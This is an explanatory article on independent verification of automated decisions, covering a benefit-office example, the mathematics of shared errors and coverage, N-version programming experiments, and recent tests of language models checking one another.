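# Independent verification of automated decisions: checking one system with another and handling their disagreements

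## What is an independent verification system?

An independent verification system is a second automated system that processes the same case as a first one so that the two results can be compared. Banks, tax authorities, hospitals and benefit offices use software to decide cases, and it sometimes decides them wrongly. The first system, whose decision takes effect unless something stops it, is called the primary system, and the organisation using it is the deployer. The second system, called the verifier, runs outside that organisation. If the results differ, a person with authority over the case or a rule agreed in advance determines the outcome.

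The technique and much of its vocabulary come from safety engineering, where aircraft and railway signalling systems have compared the outputs of separately written programs for decades. Some of the terms fit a benefit office less well than others.

### One application, followed through

In a hypothetical example, a housing benefit pays €600 a month minus 30 per cent of the claimant's monthly income. A part-time baker applies and sends a payslip showing €904 for March. The office's primary system calculates an award of €328.80. The office also sends the application form and the payslip to an outside body, whose verifier applies the same rule, rounds to the nearest euro and arrives at €329.

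A comparator then subtracts one figure from the other. If the difference is above a threshold, which the office has set at €5, it counts as a disagreement. Here the difference is 20 cents, so the comparator reports agreement and the office pays without the baker learning that a check took place.

In April the bakery changes its payroll, and the next payslip shows €1,000 for five weeks. The primary system treats this as one month's income and calculates €300. The verifier uses the dates on the payslip to convert the five weeks' pay into a monthly income of €866.67, and calculates €340. The gap is now €40, so the comparator reports a disagreement and the decision does not take effect.

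A disagreement doesn't show which figure is right. With three systems, the office could accept a figure that two of them agreed on, but two systems that disagree can't produce a majority. The office can pass the case to a caseworker (escalation), who checks the dates and rules that the award is €340 (arbitration). Or it can apply a resolution rule, such as paying the higher figure whenever the gap is under €50. This rule is fast and cheap, and it happens to give the right answer in April, but it would have overpaid if the verifier had made the mistake. Because the baker has rent to pay while the dispute is open, a sensible office also chooses a safe default, which is the least harmful action available in the meantime. Here it could pay €300 at once, since neither system calculated a lower award.

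If the verifier also treated the five weeks' pay as a month's, both systems would return €300, the comparator would report agreement on the wrong amount, and the baker would lose €40. This is a shared error, and no threshold can reveal it. The threshold matters only for errors that produce different results. With a €50 threshold, the office would have missed the April mistake even if the verifier was correct, and with a ten-cent threshold, it would send harmless rounding differences to its caseworkers.

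### Why not simply have a person check?

The usual safeguard against a bad automated decision is a human reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined the assumptions behind this safeguard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and judged many of them too optimistic. The paper largely describes reviewers who could not do the job their organisations had nominally given them. For example, between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

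Even a reviewer with time and authority is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the EU's AI Act, which describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The mammogram result is stronger evidence because the experimenters knew which suggestions were wrong, whereas a high rate of agreement could simply mean that the tool is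 good, as the EDPS acknowledges.

Rare errors make the problem worse, because a reviewer who almost never sees a mistake stops looking hard for one. The reviewer also can't rely on the primary system to flag its own difficult cases. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare eligibility system, which should alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, but may continue without doing so if it has no explicit mechanism for handing over the case. The baker's April payslip is a similar case, because the primary system processed it as an ordinary payslip with an ordinary number on it.

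A verifier helps with part of human oversight. It can recalculate thousands of cases and give the caseworker a short list, with a specific question about each one. "Why did one calculation give €300 and the other €340?" is easier to investigate than "Is €300 acceptable?" But the EDPS, following Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Of these, a verifier supplies only information. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides still cannot change a decision when the verifier's result differs. The EDPS also warns that organisations may use human review as an excuse for deploying a defective system, and they could use a verifier in the same way.

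One remedy the EDPS discusses is the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks a critical decision. In the sequential form, one operator decides and another then confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel form, both assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's conclusions. The EDPS considers the sequential form well suited to administrative work, where there is time to deliberate, and sees the parallel form as a way to keep the first judgement from biasing the other. These recommendations concern two human operators. With two machines, time is mostly not a constraint, and the parallel form's protection against a misleading first answer matters more.

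### Choices in the design

The baker's verifier repeated the whole calculation, but it could have tested only whether the award had certain properties. Aviation engineers call the first kind of monitor a comparator and the second a plausibility check. *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* (Hübener, Luckner and Weber, 2024) applies both to the software that turns a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The comparator checks the software's output against that of a functionally independent alternative, while the plausibility check tests only whether the aircraft's behaviour is acceptable. One plausibility check trips if the pilot commands more than half of the available roll and the aircraft, in normal flight, rolls more slowly than 3.4 degrees per second. It doesn't calculate the correct roll rate. Of the 24 monitoring functions tested in simulation, only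 three were comparators.

Complexity is one reason for that preference. Flight control software has become so complex that comparing it with a dissimilar version is difficult and sometimes impossible, according to *Monitoring of flight control laws*, a project summary from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Simple checks are also less likely to contain errors, but they are less sensitive to plausible mistakes. A benefit office might check that every award lies between €0 and €600 and that awards fall as income rises, and the baker's wrong €300 would pass both tests. A check that the payslip covers one calendar month would have caught the mistake, if somebody had thought to include it.

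*Tolerance of Design Faults*, a 2011 survey of the field by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, mentions three intermediate forms: a second program that does the calculation less accurately, one that works on the main program's intermediate results, and one that runs the calculation backwards. For example, working backwards from an award of €300 gives a monthly income of €1,000. If the tax authority's records show that the baker earns €200 a week, or about €870 a month, there is an error somewhere.

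A separate choice is whether to check decisions before or after they take effect. Checking beforehand can prevent harm, which is why the EDPS considers oversight at that stage the most consequential. However, every decision must then wait for the verifier, and payments may stop if it breaks down. Checking afterwards delays nobody, but an error stays in force until someone finds and reverses it. Correcting a payment three months late may not undo the harm to a claimant with no savings.

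The office must also decide how many cases to check. The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions for people to review, but has two reservations. Reviewers see the sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample get no protection. An office could solve the first problem by holding a random twentieth of its decisions until the check is complete. The second is harder to solve, because at one case in twenty, even a perfect verifier leaves about 95 of every 100 wrong decisions unexamined. A sample can estimate how often the primary system errs, but it does little for the particular baker. Software also weakens the original reason for sampling, the scarcity of reviewers' time, although somebody or something must still settle each disagreement.

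Finally, verifiers differ in whether they receive the first answer. A plausibility check needs it, because that answer is what it tests. A full recalculation doesn't, and seeing the answer would not change the result of a fixed formula. It may make a large difference to a person, or to a language model reading a file of letters and forms. For human reviewers of AI agents' work, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends requiring an independent judgement before showing the agent's recommendation, at least where a shallow check is likely and could have serious consequences. The EDPS describes the same order of work in radiology. Hiding the answer is not enough if the inputs already contain it. If the office had sent the verifier a data field reading "monthly income: €1,000" instead of the payslip, the verifier would have had no dates to work with and would have repeated the mistake.

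### Arrangements that resemble it

Many deployers already have some kind of check that is easily mistaken for independent verification. The simplest is a system that reviews its own output, for example by attaching a confidence score. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, rejects this as unreliable and recommends a separate component that shares no code, model weights or runtime dependencies with the model it checks. That advice is sound, but the entry's claim that the separate component "does not share failure modes with the model itself" is too strong, because separate code can still embody the same misunderstanding, as happened with the baker's shared error.

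A second model inside the same organisation meets the technical requirement for independence but is not independent in other respects. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which covers checking software during development, lists three parameters that the engineering body IEEE uses to define independence. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own assessment. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check and decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget. If the benefit office's own data team built the verifier, a director embarrassed by its results could still raise the threshold, narrow the range of cases or cut the funding, however good the software was.

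US bank regulators put less weight on organisational separation. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, they look for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to bring about changes. They hold that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' position in the organisation. Banks may compare a model with other models as part of this work, but they do so to assess the model's reliability, not to recalculate each applicant's loan decision. Validation generally happens before the model's first use, with monitoring afterwards. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

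A periodic audit differs in the same way, even when outsiders conduct it. An auditor might establish that an office gets two awards in a hundred wrong and explain why, without identifying the people who received them. An independent verification organisation, a licensed body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria, also differs in this way. Independent verification in the sense used here produces a result for each case it checks, so it can stop a particular decision.

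### The engineering origin

Powell and colleagues trace the idea of detecting errors through dissimilar computations to the nineteenth century and Dionysius Lardner's analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers. Its modern form dates from the 1970s. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which two or more teams write the same program without contact. A common specification fixes the program's function, the data formats, the points at which the versions will exchange results, how those results are compared and what happens after each outcome. The teams use different algorithms and programming languages. When the versions run together, another program compares their outputs and selects one, often by majority. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that programs written separately would be much less likely to contain identical faults.

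Other researchers of the period developed the recovery block, in which a program's result must pass an acceptance test and an alternative program runs if it fails. The plausibility check derives from this method, and the full recalculation derives from N-version programming. The extra programs increase development costs. Powell and colleagues cite a study of one fault-tolerant system in operation, for which the added development cost was between 42 and 71 per cent, not counting the initial requirements.

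The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, uses one program to check another. Each flight control computer has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which runs different software. According to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006), when the two channels' results diverge significantly, the computer's links to the outside are cut and a standby computer takes over almost instantly. The design therefore has a comparator, a threshold and a safe default, but it differs from what a benefit office needs in two ways. First, the check is not an outside one, because one manufacturer is responsible for both channels. Second, the aircraft has a spare computer, so nobody needs to find out in flight which channel was right, whereas the baker's caseworker has to find out which result is right before anyone can make the correct payment.

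Two programs written from the same specification also inherit its errors. Hübener and colleagues state that nearly all serious incidents and accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, so they want a monitor to have its own requirements. If a benefit office's rulebook misstates the law, two teams could program it faultlessly and both systems would make the same unlawful awards. Even when the specification is sound, writing the programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will contain different mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the assumption that different versions fail independently has proved untenable.

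## How many errors does disagreement between two systems reveal?

Coverage is the share of the primary system's errors that the verifier exposes by disagreeing. If the two systems failed independently, coverage would be nearly complete, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Separately built programs don't fail independently, so an office needs to know how much overlapping errors reduce coverage. For yes-or-no decisions, coverage depends only on the error rate of each system and the degree to which they err on the same cases.

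### The rate of shared error

Let p₁ be the share of cases the primary system gets wrong and p₂ the share the verifier gets wrong. Suppose each case has two possible answers, "eligible" and "not eligible". If both systems get a case wrong, they must give the same wrong answer, so the rate of shared error is the share of cases that both get wrong.

With unrelated errors, that rate is p₁ × p₂, just as the chance of rolling two sixes is a sixth of a sixth. In practice, hard cases tend to defeat both systems, and the product is then too low. To correct it, mark every case with a 1 if the primary system is wrong and a 0 if it is right, and do the same for the verifier. The averages of the two sets of marks are p₁ and p₂. If you multiply the two marks for each case, the result is 1 only when both systems are wrong, so the average of these results is the rate of shared error. The amount by which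 it exceeds p₁ × p₂ is the covariance. Error correlation, written ρ, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two sets of marks. For marks of 0 and 1 with an average of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to language models that judge the same claims. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the additional overlap because the systems tend to fail on the same cases.

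Whatever the correlation, the two error rates limit how large or small the overlap can be. Two systems can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. At the other extreme, two systems that are each wrong in 60 per cent of cases must both be wrong in at least 20 per cent, because otherwise their errors would fill more than the whole set. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ shared error ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

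For systems that are usually right, the lower bound is zero, which is no help in practice. The upper bound is the worst case, where the less accurate system repeats every mistake of the more accurate one.

Coverage follows directly:

coverage = 1 − shared error / p₁

Gorbett and colleagues divide by the smaller of the two error rates instead, so their coverage always refers to the more accurate system. The two definitions give the same result when the primary system is more accurate.

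### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an office makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. Its primary system gets 500 of them wrong (5 per cent), and the verifier gets 1,000 wrong (10 per cent).

If the two systems' errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 5 per cent of 10 per cent of the 10,000 cases, or 50 cases. The primary system alone is wrong in 450 cases, and the verifier alone in 950. The systems disagree in all 1,400 of these cases, so the office escalates them. This reveals 450 of the primary system's 500 errors, a coverage of 90 per cent. The other 950 escalated cases are false alarms, because the primary system was right.

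The square root in the formula is about 0.065. If ρ is 0.3, the second term adds nearly 2 percentage points, and the shared errors rise from 50 to about 246. The office escalates about 1,008 cases, and coverage falls to about 51 per cent, although neither system has become less accurate. The table gives the results for other values of ρ.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Shared errors | Primary errors exposed | False alarms | Cases escalated | Coverage |
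|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 950 | 1,400 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 115 | 385 | 885 | 1,269 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 254 | 754 | 1,008 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 377 | 123 | 623 | 746 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

In the last row, the verifier repeats all 500 of the primary system's wrong decisions and adds 500 of its own. Caseworkers would review only the 500 cases where the systems disagree, and would find the primary system right each time. A manager who didn't know about the 500 shared errors could reasonably conclude that the primary system was excellent and the verifier a nuisance.

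Fewer disagreements can therefore mean either a worse check or a better one. If the office replaced the verifier with one that was wrong in only 5.6 per cent of cases, and whose errors were unrelated to the primary system's, about 1,000 cases would again be escalated, but coverage would be about 94 per cent. The office couldn't distinguish this situation from the one with 51 per cent coverage by the number of disagreements alone.

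Somebody has to examine cases on which the systems agree to find out whether their errors are correlated. In the example, about 0.6 per cent of the agreed decisions are wrong if the errors are unrelated, and about 2.7 per cent if the correlation is 0.3. A random sample of 500 agreed cases would therefore contain roughly 3 errors or 14, a large enough difference to notice. This review takes up reviewers' time on cases that look settled, so an office under pressure will be tempted to skip it.

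At a given correlation, the verifier also misses a larger share of errors as the primary system improves. If the primary system were wrong in 1 per cent of cases and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.3 would be almost the highest possible, and the verifier would miss nearly all 100 errors. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report the correlation as a fraction of the maximum possible at the given error rates. In the 10,000-decision example, that fraction is 0.3 divided by 0.69, or about 0.44.

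### Arguing Machines

The best-known experiment with this design comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) paired a "black box" primary system, whose workings they did not need to see, with a second system trained separately for the same task. They sent disagreements above a fixed threshold to a human supervisor. They tried this first on photographs and then on cars.

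The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the main object in a picture. The primary system was ResNet-50 and the second was VGG-16, both image classifiers from the 2010s. The top-1 error rate is the share of pictures for which a model's first choice is wrong, and the top-5 error rate is the share for which the right label is missing from its five best guesses. The comparator reported a disagreement whenever the two models' first choices differed, which happened on 11,645 pictures, or 23.3 per cent of the set.

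| Arrangement | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both models combined, no human | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Human checks a random 23.3% of pictures | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Human checks the 23.3% with a disagreement | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would label every disputed picture correctly; no human took part in the experiment. Real arbitrators make mistakes, so 10.7 and 2.8 per cent are the best results the method could have achieved. The random check is a useful comparison because it assumes the same perfect person. Sending that person the disputed pictures removed more than twice as many errors as sending the same number of pictures chosen at random. Without the person, combining the two models barely helped.

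Coverage was 57.6 per cent for top-1 errors and 64.6 per cent for top-5 errors. Of the disputed pictures, 62.4 per cent were top-1 errors by the primary system. Only 22.2 per cent were top-5 errors, because two models can differ on their first choice while both have the right label in their top five.

Fridman and colleagues were surprised that two similar networks, trained on the same pictures, "do not fail the same way", but their figures are less encouraging. The error rates and the share of disputed pictures that ResNet-50 had wrong imply that both networks were wrong on about 20 per cent of all pictures, compared with the 7 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. In about half of these cases the networks chose different wrong labels, and only that difference revealed the error. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong networks would always have agreed, and disagreement would have revealed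 about 20 per cent of ResNet-50's errors instead of 57.6 per cent.

The shared-error formula counts cases in which both systems are wrong, but some of those cases still produce a disagreement when many answers are possible. So an office that compares the exact amounts of two awards will catch errors that it would miss by comparing only whether each system found the claimant eligible.

The second experiment was closer to independent verification, because the researchers had no access to the primary system's software. That system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane. The data came from 16 Tesla cars and covered 420 hours of driving under Autopilot, or 45 million video frames. The researchers trained their own neural network to predict the steering angle from the images of a forward-facing camera and how those images had changed over the previous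 second.

To measure disagreement, the researchers capped both steering angles at 10 degrees to either side and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. They then added up the differences between the two angles over one second (30 frames) and compared the total with a threshold. The best threshold was 10, equivalent to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees.

To test the measure, the researchers used 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. They treated each one as a situation that a human handled better. This is a rough stand-in for error, since drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to any mistake. The researchers counted the period from five seconds before each disengagement to one second after it as time when the systems should disagree.

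Fridman and colleagues say in their abstract that the method predicts 90.4 per cent of challenging disengagements, which is the paper's main result. But the body of the paper shows that they derived this figure from a mean error rate of 9.6 per cent, which averages missed disengagements and false alarms. They also drew their test windows equally from disengagement periods and ordinary driving, although ordinary driving takes up nearly all the time on a real road.

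If the 6,500 disengagements all fell within the 420 hours, the six-second periods around them would add up to about 11 hours. If both error rates were 9.6 per cent, the system would raise alarms during about 10 of those 11 hours and during about 39 of the remaining 409. About four-fifths of the alarm time would therefore be false, which amounts to between five and six minutes of false alarms in every hour of driving. The team installed a working version in a Tesla Model S, where it displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds. They reported that it seemed to work reliably in evening traffic, but gave no count of its false alarms.

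The training data also limited which errors the second system could detect. The network learned to steer from periods when Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, so it learned to imitate the system it was checking. It could detect departures from Autopilot's usual behaviour, but if Autopilot regularly took a certain kind of bend badly, the network would probably have learned to do the same.

The 2017 abstract states that disagreement is enough to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy when a human supervises the disputed cases. The 2019 version by Fridman and colleagues rightly omits "arbitrarily". Even a perfect human can't correct errors on which the systems agree, and such errors affected more than one picture in ten in the ImageNet test.

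### Choosing the threshold

A comparator needs no threshold for yes-or-no answers, but when the systems calculate an amount or a score, as in the baker's case, the office has to choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement. For a given pair of systems, moving this threshold can't reduce both missed errors and false alarms.

Fridman and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest average of the two error rates. This weights the missed disengagement rate and the false alarm rate equally, even though the car spends far more time in ordinary driving. The average also leaves out the consequences of each error. A driver who gets a false alarm every few minutes will soon stop paying attention, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but the possibility that a missed warning could kill someone is a reason to lower it.

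When the primary system's errors are rare, most alarms are false. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one system is wrong whenever the two disagree. The rate of useful alarms is therefore the primary system's error rate, p₁, minus the rate at which both systems are wrong, and the rate of false alarms is the verifier's error rate, p₂, minus the same amount. If the verifier is less accurate than the primary system, most alarms are false, however correlated the errors are. A higher correlation increases the false share, because it removes equal numbers of useful and false alarms, and there are fewer useful ones to begin with.

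In the 10,000-decision example with unrelated errors, 450 of the 1,400 escalated cases were real errors, about one in three. Suppose the primary system improves until it is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, while the verifier is still wrong in 10 per cent. The office would then escalate 1,040 cases to find 45 errors, or one in 23. Coverage would still be 90 per cent, but caseworkers would spend nearly all their time confirming correct decisions. A verifier that was wrong in 1 per cent of cases would reduce the load to about 149 cases, a third of them real errors. When the primary system is very accurate, a mediocre verifier therefore creates many unnecessary reviews, even if the two systems' errors are unrelated.

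Whether one real error in 23 alarms justifies the reviews depends on the costs. If a review costs €20 and an undetected error does €400 of harm, reviewing pays for itself when at least one alarm in 20 is real. The office should apply that test to the additional cases a lower threshold would flag, not to the average of all its alarms, because cases with small differences usually contain fewer real errors than cases with large ones.

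Researchers at Stanford faced the same problem with a type of commercial software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor made of five separately designed models, each trained to do the same task as the primary model. The monitor doesn't need access to the primary model's inner workings. It reports how many of the five agree with the primary model, and the hospital decides how much disagreement warrants review.

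Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans. When the primary model reported a bleed, alerts improved accuracy enough to outweigh the false alarms, however common bleeds were among the patients. When it reported no bleed, alerts brought modest gains where bleeds were common. Where bleeds were rare, a negative report was almost always right already, and the false alarms often outweighed any improvement. A single threshold for both kinds of report would therefore have been a poor choice, and a threshold that suits an emergency department may not suit a clinic with healthier patients. The monitor also tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that closely resemble bleeding, which are difficult for radiologists as well.

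### Later tests with language models

Image classifiers from the 2010s are a weak guide to what happens when two large language models check each other. More recent tests use the same design, accepting answers on which the two systems agree and sending the rest to a person.

In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had two pairs of models from 2025 transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. The first pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL, and the second was Llama 4 and Grok 4. On a test page with about 380 entries to fill in, a person had to correct 70 for the first pair and 100 for the second. Claude and Qwen had word error rates of 8.7 and 4.4 per cent. Yi multiplied these rates and concluded that fewer than one in 250 accepted entries should contain an error.

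That product is an upper limit only if the errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives a little over 2 per cent, more than five times as much. However, two models that misread a word differently will still disagree. On the test page, Claude and Qwen both read the name Taibout as "Taitbout", so the entry passed without a person seeing it. Llama and Grok both dropped the faint accent from Douvillé. Yi attributes both mistakes to print so unclear that any reader might have made them, and accepts that no check based on agreement can find errors of this kind.

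One page is a small test. In a larger run, Yi had a person check one randomly chosen agreed entry from each of 60 columns and found no errors. This is the right kind of check, but finding no errors in a sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5 per cent. Yi had also started with 210 columns and removed those on which the models did badly, identifying them partly by the models' disagreement.

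*A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 pro on 321 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The two models gave the same answer to 257 questions, and 13 of those answers were wrong. A reviewer who saw only the 64 disputed questions would have missed these 13 errors. Accuracy on the agreed questions was 94.9 per cent, not significantly higher than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the whole set. Many of the disagreements came from mistakes by o1 pro, as one would expect when the second system is less accurate.

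Gorbett and colleagues measured coverage on a larger scale. They gave 15 openly available models true and false claims from five datasets and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. They took each model's verdict from its yes-or-no answer and, separately, from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether a claim is true. Average coverage was 39 per cent with one type of probe and 43 per cent with another, so more than half of the more accurate probe's errors went unnoticed. Some of the claims were hard for the models, and a well-tested benefit calculation should have much lower error rates. But low error rates alone don't guarantee high coverage, as the 10,000-decision example shows.

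The same experiment separates the two terms of the shared-error formula. With plain answers, adjusted so that the models said "yes" as often as the probes did, 13.3 per cent of the false claims were accepted by both models. With one type of probe, the figure was 9.1 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes making fewer errors rather than different ones. The first term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent.

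Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present each system with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A system that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two systems each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two systems both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, in which both systems accept the false claim and reject the true one. The method therefore gives a minimum, and a system trained to be consistent can pass the test and still be wrong.

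A disagreement score is sometimes more useful than a plain match or mismatch, because an office can set a threshold or send its reviewers the worst cases first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, obtain a score by running the first model's answer through a second model, which assigns a probability to each word or word fragment. The score, called perplexity, is the inverse of the typical probability, so an answer scores 4 if every fragment has a probability of one in four. If the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns a much higher probability to 1941, the score is high.

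The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would score higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give 0.50. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rate averaged 0.73 for the second model's score, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

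In that study, having the second model answer the knowledge-test questions itself and comparing the two answers worked about as well as the reading score, at 0.76 against 0.75 for pairs in which one model was clearly more accurate. On school mathematics problems, it worked far better, at 0.90 against 0.62. Asking the second model directly whether the first answer was right scored only 0.52 on the knowledge test and 0.60 on mathematics. Answering the question again takes more computing time, but for a task like calculating an award, these results favour a verifier that does the calculation itself over one that reads the first result and gives an opinion.

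The score also failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5 checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions, on which the two models were almost equally accurate, the score achieved 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty achieved 0.85 on the same questions.

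## How independent are two separately built systems?

The best evidence on shared errors in ordinary software comes from an experiment published in 1986. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling, but nobody had rigorously tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a test in which 27 people wrote the same program without contact with one another.

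### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, determine whether they came from a threatening object and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier study had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions by email to avoid dropping hints in conversation. Every finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

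Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than chance would explain, with eight failing on the same input in some cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

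In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson reported that a single version of the program failed on average on 0.07 per cent of inputs, and a majority vote among three versions failed on 0.004 per cent. The vote fails when at least two of the three versions fail, so if the versions had failed independently, it would have failed on no more than about 1.5 inputs in a million. It actually failed on about 40 in a million, which was still only about a seventeenth as often as a single version.

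These averages imply that when one version failed, a second failed on the same input 2 to 6 per cent of the time. A verifier would therefore have caught at least 94 per cent of the primary system's failures, compared with more than 99.9 per cent if the failures had been unrelated. The failures were not independent, but comparing two of these programs would still have been a good check.

### The dispute over the result

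Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not tested the method. In their view, N-version programming is a rigorous development process, and Knight and Leveson had measured a "casual programming process" in a classroom. They conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs, in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among those faults.

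Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, that caused failures on the same input. A comparator checks only outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the underlying faults are identical. The critics had published no failure rates for their six programs. In an earlier study by one of the critics, John Kelly, the average version failed on 27 per cent of inputs, though Kelly may have picked difficult inputs on purpose.

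A NASA experiment strengthened Knight and Leveson's case. Four universities produced 20 programs by a process close to the one the critics recommended. A group that included Kelly ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. However, single programs failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and votes of three on 0.02 per cent, only about double the rate that independent failures would give. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the rate was more than 20 times what independence would give. The overlap evidently varies a great deal between projects, so an office can't assume that one project's figure applies to its own systems.

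The expectation of independence came from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that physical parts wear out separately, so a spare greatly improves reliability, but that the same doesn't automatically hold for design mistakes. The argument about software continued for years. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable, and Michael Lyu had been one of the original critics.

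### Why hard cases defeat separate teams

Knight and Leveson had expected their result. People solving a difficult problem tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as the boundary between two conditions, even when they work alone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

A small calculation shows how much correlation this can produce. Suppose an office makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. In 9,000 of them, the claimant has a regular monthly salary, and any competent program has a 1 per cent chance of error. The other 1,000 claimants have irregular pay, and the chance of error is 40 per cent. Two teams write programs without contact, and within each group of claims the two programs' errors are unrelated.

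Each program makes about 490 errors, 90 on the regular claims and 400 on the irregular ones. Both programs are wrong on about one regular claim (1 per cent of 1 per cent of 9,000) and 160 irregular claims (40 per cent of 40 per cent of 1,000). They therefore share 161 errors, compared with the 24 expected by chance from their overall error rates. The error correlation is about 0.3, and coverage is 67 per cent.

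The correlation in this example comes entirely from some claims being harder than others, since neither team copied from the other. It would vanish if every claim had the same 4.9 per cent chance of error. Keeping the teams apart, even strictly, is therefore not enough to make their systems' errors independent.

More testing may not do much to prevent separately built programs from failing together. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind such failures. They suggest that test designers overlook the same cases as the programmers.

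### Language models and their shared mistakes

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to produce that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. But language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because they learn from overlapping collections of text and some are modified copies of the same base model.

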